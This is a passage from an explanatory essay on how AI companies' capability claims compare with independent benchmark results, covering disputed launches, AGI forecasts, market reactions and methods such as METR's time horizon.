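The errors may also have misled careful researchers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, pooled the runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% however many times the models were run. About 58% of the original problems had no known error, so errors in the benchmark may explain part of this apparent limit. The closeness of 57% and 58% could also be a coincidence, because a problem with an error may still be solvable.

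The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports that, on the corrected problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest set. Epoch ran these tests independently with its standard harness, and the resulting figure is more than three times the one critics had doubted.

### Llama 4's leaderboard rank

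When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high rank on LMArena, a leaderboard where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The version that took second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement called it experimental, but developers who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version, which LMArena later ranked around 32nd. Meta later admitted to promoting scores for a version that developers couldn't get, according to *Nobody's Perfect*.

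Meta's launch is harder to excuse than OpenAI's o3 preview. OpenAI had shown a model that nobody could use yet, so customers knew they were waiting for it. Meta launched one model with the score of another that had the same name. A leaderboard based on votes also makes this substitution more effective, because a friendlier or longer answer can win votes without being more correct.

### GPT-5 and the "PhD-level expert"

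In August 2025, Altman introduced GPT-5 by comparing GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student, and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. A year earlier, when o1 beat experts with doctorates on one science test, OpenAI had warned against concluding that the model matched such experts in general.

Altman hadn't named a test, so outsiders had no figure to check and responded with anecdotes. In one popular example, GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. Altman said that a faulty switch, meant to send hard questions to a stronger model, had made GPT-5 seem much dumber on its first day. He may have been right about many of the complaints, but users couldn't tell a broken switch from a weak model. By October, Futurism's *Do the Math* was referring to the model's "purported" PhD-level intelligence.

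OpenAI's own figures suggest that Altman exaggerated in August when he described GPT-5 as an "expert in any subject". On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5's work was as good as a professional's or better 38.8% of the time. Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 70.9% for that newer model. Most jobs don't require a doctorate, so GDPval isn't quite a test of Altman's claim.

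### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. According to The Decoder, Bloom marked a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution. Erdős's problems are scattered over so many papers that Bloom had missed quite a few solutions.

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American.

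Sellke correctly wrote that these problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

The verb "found" contributed to the mistake. A mathematician can find a solution by working it out or by looking in a library, and Sellke's readers could have taken it either way. But Weil's post falsely called the problems "previously unsolved", and he added that they had been open for decades.

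Some critics then made the opposite mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, so it was not presenting the work as its own. The searches were also useful, and within months AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding old papers.

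### The problems that AI did solve

The next claim failed in the same way. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had got a language model to solve Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the two kept going. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was open, so they made the problems sound easier than they were.

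By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The mathematician Terence Tao called it a milestone, but his description was much more careful than Weil's. He said the AI had worked "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on an initial attempt. He added that the solution fitted the spirit of the problem, whose wording needed some reconstruction, and that there were similar results with similar proofs.

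Companies also began to report new and old solutions separately, but their counts still needed checking. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) checked one of Google DeepMind's counts and found fewer clear successes than the total suggested.

| Date | Claim | What a closer look showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 solved 10 unsolved problems | All 10 had published solutions |
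| December 2025 | A language model solved Problem 333 | Erdős had settled it in 1977 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728 | New as far as anyone knows, but close to earlier results |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind solved 4 problems and found old solutions to 9, after trying 700 | The claim already separated the two kinds |
| May 2026 | A Google DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 problems | The 9 statements came from 7 problems, of which 4 were clearly resolved |
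| May 2026 | OpenAI's model settled the unit distance problem | Nine mathematicians commented on the proof and its importance, and others soon improved the result |

Weil's claim was false when he made it, but a claim of the same kind was true within three months. By January, language models could do more than look things up.

Mathematicians also increasingly record their use of AI. Tao started a web page that tracks what AI tools have contributed to the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% did by August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

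Even an accurate record of successes leaves out a lot. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody gives different models the same problems.

Their benchmark addresses most of these complaints. Bloom chose the most interesting and apparently difficult problems still open in August 2026, which made 68 tasks. Each model gets one attempt per task, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove the conjecture in a form that the proof checker Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 tasks (3%), and the other four models solved none.

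Bloom had picked problems that had defeated specialists, often for decades, so a score of 3% is better than it looks next to the headlines. A mathematician who solved two of them in a month would be famous. The score may also understate mathematical ability, since a model can find the right idea but run out of money while translating it into Lean. It is a poor guide to performance on Erdős problems in general, many of which are obscure and much easier.

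### Why the figures differed

In three of the five cases, the company released a different model from the one it had described. In the other two, it released the same model, and the problem was the wording of its claim.

| Case | Different model version | Different computation | Different harness | Undisclosed interest | Ambiguous or false wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |
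| o3 on FrontierMath | Yes | Probably | Possibly | Yes, the funding | No, but easy to misread |
| Llama 4 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it | Same name for two versions |
| GPT-5 as an expert | No | No | The faulty switch on the first day | No sign of it | Yes, "PhD-level" |
| GPT-5 and Erdős | No | No | No | No sign of it | Yes, "found" and "unsolved" |

A company's undisclosed interest in a benchmark gives outsiders a reason to doubt its score, even though the interest doesn't change the score by itself and the company may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI could have avoided most of the trouble over FrontierMath by letting Epoch disclose OpenAI's interest in November 2024.

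A large gap can also arise without cheating. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from the company Poetiq that runs Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop and improves its answers step by step. The harness raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. That 23-point gap, with the same model, is larger than the 15-point gap in the argument over o3 and FrontierMath.

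### How often do company claims fail?

We can't answer that question from these five cases, because they are well known only because they went wrong. Nobody knows how many other cases there were, which is the same defect Tao found in lists of AI successes.

There seems to be no systematic comparison of companies' scores with independent ones. A researcher could make one by collecting every score from a year of launches, looking for an independent test on the same benchmark, and calculating for each pair

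gap = company's score − independent score.

She would have to separate out the pairs in which the company and the outside tester used the same model version, amount of computation and harness. Chance affects both tests, so the company's score should be higher in some of these pairs and lower in others. If it were higher in most of them, the companies might be choosing their best runs. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will typically score within about 5 points of 50%, but the best of five such runs averages about 56%.

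So far there are only scattered pairs of company-reported and independent scores. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for a smaller model, o3-mini, and Epoch measured 11%, a gap of 21 points. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the public can't see the problems, so a rise from 30% to 60% might mean much better mathematics or just more success on problems that turned out to be easy. Two gaps on one benchmark, both from the same company and within months of each other, are not enough to estimate how companies behave in general.

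Many claims have held up. ARC Prize ran its own tests and confirmed GPT-5.2's results on its puzzles, and OpenAI marked them as verified in its table of scores. In September 2026, Epoch ranked GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics on its own index of many benchmarks, with a record score, although Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software engineering. Companies also sometimes publish unfavorable results about their own models. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 invented facts in 33% of its answers to questions about people, and o4-mini in 48%, both higher rates than the older o1's.

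Some cautious statements have held up no better than the boastful ones. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By September, GPT-6 Astra was learning ARC Prize's own games in about half as many moves as people needed, though what counts as paradigm-shifting innovation is still debatable.

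## Do announcements change what people expect of AI?

Independent checks of what a company claims at a launch can take months. Before then, forecasters can move their predicted dates for AGI earlier, investors can move money, and officials can repeat the company's predictions in speeches. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the company's claims, because a launch usually brings a better model on the same day, and either could raise expectations.

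A researcher could separate the effect of a claim from the effect of the model itself by showing people the same result described in different words. She could also look for cases where someone made a big claim without a new model, or released a much better model without a big claim. Most of the evidence on AI launches mixes the two effects, so it can show that expectations changed but rarely why.

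### Promises that turn into requirements

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) studied how statements about the future shape technology in the present. His central claim was that promises turn into requirements. His cases were a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

Suppose an engineer tells her directors that a new membrane could halve the cost of purifying water. The directors give her six chemists and three years, and will now judge the project by whether it meets that target. A rival firm hears about the project and starts its own to avoid falling behind, which makes the first firm more reluctant to stop. Neither firm can now easily abandon its project, although neither has purified any water yet.

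This line of research became known as the sociology of expectations. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies it to essays about AGI. It summarises *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) as arguing that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. Many promises fail anyway. According to the Expectations Network, a group of researchers in this field, early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results.

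Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that people's expectations vary predictably with how close they are to the research and how new the field is. They interviewed researchers, policymakers and surgeons about transplanting animal organs into people, and held focus groups with the public.

If the theory applies to AI, claims made at a launch would attract money and staff before outsiders could check them, and would then become commitments that are hard to abandon. When results fell short, companies would reword the promise instead of dropping it. People who work with the models would react differently from people who only read about them.

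Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimated in July 2026 that large technology companies would invest perhaps $600 billion in AI that year. He explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that because chips have a limited lifespan, the data centres would have to bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return. That was far more than they were earning.

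Companies have also changed how they word their promises about AI. Around the start of 2026, Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* quoted executives who no longer liked the term. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called it "outdated", and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called it marketing "hypnosis". But by September, OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

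These examples fit the theory, but almost any outcome would. Under the theory, a promise helped to bring about the technology if it works and was hype if it doesn't. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype makes people feel they must act before an opportunity vanishes. This is plausible, but finding out how much any particular announcement matters takes measurements.

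### AGI forecasts in 2025 and 2026

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, people forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system. At the start of 2025 the median forecast was July 2031, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). OpenAI had released o1 months earlier and had already previewed o3, so the median included any first reaction to them.

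Wiblin recalls that forecasts of AGI arriving soon spread through the AI world around that time, and company leaders encouraged them. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away. But over the next year the median Metaculus forecast shifted later by more than two years, to November 2033, so forecasters evidently didn't just adopt the companies' dates.

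Wiblin attributes the change mainly to technical findings. Many people had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, would also make models better at messier jobs such as booking a flight or organising an event. By late 2025 it mostly hadn't. Analysts also concluded that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Wiblin says he isn't very confident in this explanation. He is well informed, but this is one person's account of why others changed their minds, and nobody surveyed the forecasters.

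Opinion changed again within weeks. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying the new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of others had a similar experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that December.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
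|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | July 2031 (start of 2025) | November 2033 (January 2026) |
| First general AI system | November 2033 (January 2026) | 8 November 2030 (late July 2026) |
| First "weakly general" AI system | 23 June 2028 (by June 2026) | 3 September 2027 (late July 2026) |
| "Automated Coder", Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast | Late 2029 (about the end of 2025) | Mid 2028 (early 2026) |

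The first three rows come from Metaculus questions. The last is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which says a company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its next update, the project reported only slightly shorter forecasts.

The shift in December 2025 is some of the best evidence that AI's capabilities can change what people expect of it without much help from companies' wording. Karpathy already knew how companies described the new agents, and he changed his mind after using them. The evidence is limited, because most people who heard about the agents hadn't tried them and were reacting to enthusiastic posts by people who had.

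A published forecast can also change for reasons unrelated to a launch. Kokotajlo and others wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. Wiblin points out that when they published it, they already expected the superhuman programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story. They later pushed their forecasts back by one or two years, partly because they had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find in their first model. News articles treated the revisions as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had changed gradually. The year in the title probably influenced readers' expectations more than the forecast behind it did.

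### A date for which AGI?

As of late July 2026, Metaculus forecasts put "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and "general" AI in November 2030. People could therefore make AGI sound close or distant by choosing which date to quote. The gap of more than three years between the two dates was larger than the shift in the "general" forecast during all of 2025.

The stricter question requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks and have general robotic abilities. The system counts only once it has met every requirement, so

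date of AGI = the latest of (conversation date, benchmark date, robotics date).

Suppose a forecaster expects a system to meet the conversation and benchmark requirements in 2028 and the robotics requirement in 2031, so her answer is 2031. If a new reasoning model convinces her that the first two will be met in 2027, her answer stays the same. A good video of a robot assembling furniture might move it by a year. Real forecasters give probabilities instead of single dates, which softens the effect, but a big advance in text models can still leave a forecast that depends on robots almost unchanged.

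Surveys of experts have found a much larger effect. According to Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), asking when AI could fully automate all occupations, instead of when it could do all cognitive tasks, moves the median answer by some 70 years. Many occupations involve physical work, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. Because no new model appeared between the two questions, this is better evidence for an effect of wording than any launch, although it concerns survey questions and not announcements.

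People have to decide what a company's predicted date refers to before they can assess it. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the prediction more precisely before giving it a probability of about 6%.

### Bond yields around model releases

Unlike people who post forecasts on a website, investors lose money when they are wrong. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines what happened to US government bonds when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

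They chose bonds because the yield, the yearly return for lending to the government, depends on what people expect of the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect a catastrophe have less reason to save too. Very roughly, after allowing for inflation,

interest rate ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme event − allowance for uncertainty.

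The extreme event could be human extinction or so much wealth that savings no longer matter. The figure of 2 is a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. On this account, investors who came to expect either a boom or a catastrophe would push yields up.

Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. If the whole change came from expectations about growth, investors would have lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points per release. If it all came from expectations about the extreme event, they would have lowered its yearly probability by about 0.098 points.

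Many things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation for each. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. With 30 days on either side, it would do so 13% of the time. A different test, which shifted the yields in time instead of redrawing the dates, gave 8% and 15%. This evidence is respectable for a small sample but far from conclusive. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, when the windows overlap heavily.

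Comparing releases by how forecasts moved gives more convincing evidence. Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was large for the first group and statistically insignificant for the second. After the same correction, chance would produce the first group's result less than 1% of the time in the shorter window. Investors and forecasters seem to have been responding to some of the same news.

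It is much less clear what investors concluded from the news. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (September 2025) summed up an early version of the study, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, with the word "No", because a fall in yields appears to mean lower growth. Andrews and Farboodi now think nearly the opposite, that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI moved at all.

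Yields could also fall while investors become more optimistic. If AI mainly enriches people who already own shares, demand for safe bonds might rise, because the rich save a large part of their income. AI might also raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, a possibility that The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* discusses. In that case, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. Yields on corporate bonds also fell, which a change in the government's finances doesn't obviously explain. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, so investors may care about who will profit from AI as well as how good it is.

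These results don't separate the effect of a company's wording from the effects of the model's abilities and price. The timing is evidence against launch-day wording as the main cause, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the model and its launch post came out. Outside testers sometimes had the models by then, and companies may have dropped hints.

### Share prices and the AGI declarations

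Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement around the releases in the S&P 500 or in the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the big AI companies. Investors may have known enough about the models beforehand, or the effect may have been too small to find among the stock market's ordinary swings.

Their sample ends before the declarations of September 2026, which offer a rare chance to separate the effect of a claim from the effect of a new model's capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday, so investors had two trading days to react to it before Jensen Huang posted on Sunday that AGI had arrived. His post came with no new model and no definition of AGI. Monday was a public holiday in the United States, so investors could not react to the post until Tuesday.

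A jump in Nvidia's shares that Tuesday would still be weak evidence. If the shares usually rise or fall by 2% in a day, nobody could distinguish an extra 1% caused by the post from ordinary movement. The post also contained business news, since it mentioned how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used. Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester notes. A researcher would need dozens of such posts to estimate the effect of declaring AGI.

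### From "some expect" to "we expect"

The clearest case of a company's prediction becoming official language comes from the European Union. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason" (*Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety*, 2023). She added that some people expected them in five years and others didn't.

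By the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen's emphasis had changed. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In a budget speech that May, she presented this expectation as the Commission's own. She said that "we" had once expected this around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

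The National (2025) reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, had found that von der Leyen based the claim on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. More than 70 scientists asked her to retract it, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and the number of signatures later passed 200. In their letter, which the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, the scientists called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". A Commission spokesperson reportedly replied that the President was planning responsibly for rapid change, not making a firm prediction. That reply comes from a weak source, a website called *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, and it fits poorly with von der Leyen's words "we expect".

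This is better evidence that words have influence than the bond study, because the Commission's own disclosure connects the speech to what three executives had said. It is harder to show that the executives' words changed policy. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that they did, and point out that the Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expects a leap in capability from the next generation of models. But the Commission might have wanted to spend money on AI anyway, out of fear of falling behind the United States and China. Settling the question would require drafts of the plan from before and after officials read the executives' predictions. One institution's speeches also can't show how readily such predictions influence other governments.

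The scientists were right that a budget needs better sources than the people who stand to gain from it. But they overreached when they objected that the executives' statements didn't rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof", since nobody can formally prove a forecast. They also called von der Leyen's statement inaccurate before 2026, the year she had named, had begun. That year, models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Her prediction has held up better than one would expect from its sources, although no result could clearly prove it right or wrong because she hadn't said what "approach human reasoning" meant.

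### The public

LaCroix and colleagues argue that ambiguous words influence how the public sees AI. They support this with examples of the words from researchers, companies and headlines. Such examples can show that people could easily be misled, but not how many people are misled.

A single survey can count the people who believe that AI reasons or that AGI exists, but it can't show what convinced them. In the survey of researchers from the winter after o1's launch, 59% said that language models lack reasoning. Without answers to the same question from before the launch, we can't tell whether OpenAI's wording changed anyone's mind.

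Testing whether a label changes trust requires an experiment. Suppose 400 people use a chatbot that gives all of them the same answers, so any difference in trust can't come from the model's ability. A quarter of the answers are wrong. While they wait, half of the people see the label "thinking" and half see "processing". If the first group accepts 60% of the wrong answers and the second accepts 45%, the "thinking" label has made people trust the chatbot when they shouldn't. If the first group only rates the chatbot as friendlier, the label has had an effect, but not a very worrying one.

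A big promise can also backfire, as Altman's description of GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert may have done. Wiblin says the model was in line with the existing trend in capability, but the public saw it as a massive flop. An index by Epoch AI that combines about 40 benchmarks had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and it kept rising at that rate. People's expectations fell anyway, and Wiblin describes a story, popular among journalists and academics, that GPT-5's failure showed AI progress had more or less stopped. Altman's promise may have contributed to the disappointment by setting the standard so high, but the faulty switch on launch day and the real weaknesses of AI agents at the time could also explain much of it.

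### Forecasts that were too cautious

Much of the research on hype starts from failed promises, but cautious forecasts about AI have also failed. Wiblin said in July 2026 that his January explanation of why AGI looked further away might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. One of its main arguments was that longer thinking would make AI too expensive. Redwood Research later analyzed one set of software tasks and found that a successful AI attempt consistently cost about 3% as much as hiring a person, even as the tasks got longer. Overall, Wiblin brought his AGI forecast forward by about a year.

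Sceptics who point to AI companies' finances have had similar trouble. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* responded to the common objection that AI companies had huge valuations but little revenue. It noted that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024, and argued that many dismissals underestimated how soon AI could transform the economy. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year, according to Wiblin. That doesn't prove the valuations are right, but it suggests that customers find the products useful.

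Gizmodo went too far in the opposite direction from the companies when it concluded from the executives' retreat that large language models "simply are not capable" of reaching AGI. It cited Apple's study of four puzzles as support, but without a settled definition of AGI, it had no basis for ruling anything out.

A warning about AI can be good publicity for a company and still be correct. People also dismiss such warnings as hype, arguing that a company advertises its product by calling it dangerously powerful. Frightening stories do attract attention, and a company may benefit from that. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media.

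These cases don't show that bold forecasts are usually better, because failed bold forecasts, such as Simon and Newell's in 1958, are as easy to find as failed cautious ones. Wiblin himself notes that AI agents running a real shop or café had progressed only from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". A fair comparison would take every dated forecast from a given year, bold or cautious, and measure how far each one missed.

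Even that comparison would be flawed if the sociologists are right about promises. Suppose a sceptic predicted in 2023 that AI would progress slowly, assuming the world would spend $50 billion a year on it. Suppose companies then promised AGI, investors gave them many times that amount, and AI progressed fast. Her forecast would have been wrong partly because investors believed the companies instead of her.

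## How can a claim about capability be stated so that others can check it?

A forecast is much easier to correct if it names a measure. On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would take. Her middle guess was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Ursula von der Leyen's prediction about "human reasoning" could not be corrected this way because she named no measure.

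Claims about what a model can do today have the same problem. For others to check such a claim, the company has to specify what "can" means, which test measures the ability, and what result would prove the claim wrong.

### What "can" means

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when set up to try. A single past success is therefore not enough. Philosophers have explained human abilities in a similar way. A sleeping pianist can play a sonata because she would get through it if she woke up and tried. A model tries, in this sense, when the prompt, tools and settings direct it at the task, and it doesn't need to want to succeed.

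On this account, a failure is evidence that a model can't do something only if the tester set the model up properly. Google's PaLM solved about three times as many school word problems when the examples in its prompt included the working. A tester who had used only examples without the working would have badly underestimated the model.

A single success isn't enough either. In tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra solved one open Erdős problem in all six attempts and another in one of three attempts. "Astra can solve it" is plainly true of the first problem, but whether it is true of the second depends on how reliable a solver has to be. A mathematician who needs the proof only once would probably say it is true.

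The account leaves open how much set-up is allowed. If the prompt contains the solution, almost any model will succeed, and the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. No general rule separates help that brings out an ability from help that supplies it, so testers have to describe the set-up and let readers judge.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised a different problem for conditional accounts in 1968. Someone with a morbid fear of red sweets would take one if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose to. Similarly, a language model trained to refuse questions about explosives might answer them well if it tried, but it never tries. A safety tester should still count this as an ability, since somebody may find a way around the refusal, but a demolition company considering the model would reasonably say that it can't do the job.

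### Does the test measure the ability?

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, that their designers had not clearly defined. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

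Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for test designers. Designers should define the ability, test only that ability, and choose tasks that represent it. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test material in training. They should also use statistics to compare models, study the models' errors, and explain why the test measures what they say it does.

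Testing one ability and nothing else is hard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof about unit distances grew from 18 pages to 1.2 million lines when people translated it into a form that Lean could check, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A benchmark that accepts only Lean proofs therefore tests translation as well as mathematics. The designers accepted this because a computer can then check every answer.

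Contamination is easier to deal with if the tasks are newer than the model's training data. OpenAI was concerned that older software flaws might have affected Astra's results on a security benchmark, so it built another benchmark using flaws from the previous three months.

The review covered tests published at conferences. Many figures in a launch table come from a company's internal tests, and the review can't show whether those are better or worse.

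### METR's time horizon

The testing organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on each task. The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, is to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

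probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time. The fitting procedure picks the h and b that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Suppose the fit gives h = 12 hours and b = 0.6. The model should then succeed on about 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 71 minutes or less.

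Huxiu reported almost the same two figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours and 70 minutes, as the time the model can work on its own. If they are time horizons, they describe how long the job would take a person. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon is not the time a model can work on its own, and that when models succeed they are usually several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

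METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is already about the 40 hours Cotra had thought unlikely by the end of the year. The horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

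The models did worse on tasks that a program can't grade. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time horizon's main weakness is that it's far less precise than it looks. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the number of tasks at about 230, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model that surprised Cotra, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new report adds longer tasks, which should help, but long tasks are expensive to time, and testers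 often have to estimate how long people would need.

The horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Huxiu's figures for Astra, the 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 8, and the 80% horizon would rise from 70 minutes to 2 hours and 20 minutes. The 50% horizon would then be a little over three times the 80% horizon, instead of ten times. The choice of curve may therefore account for some of the steep drop in reliability that counts against calling Astra autonomous.

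Changing the tasks also changes the result. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, although the model was the same. The larger set also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Anyone comparing an old horizon with a new one has to check that both come from the same set of tasks.

### Tests on paid work

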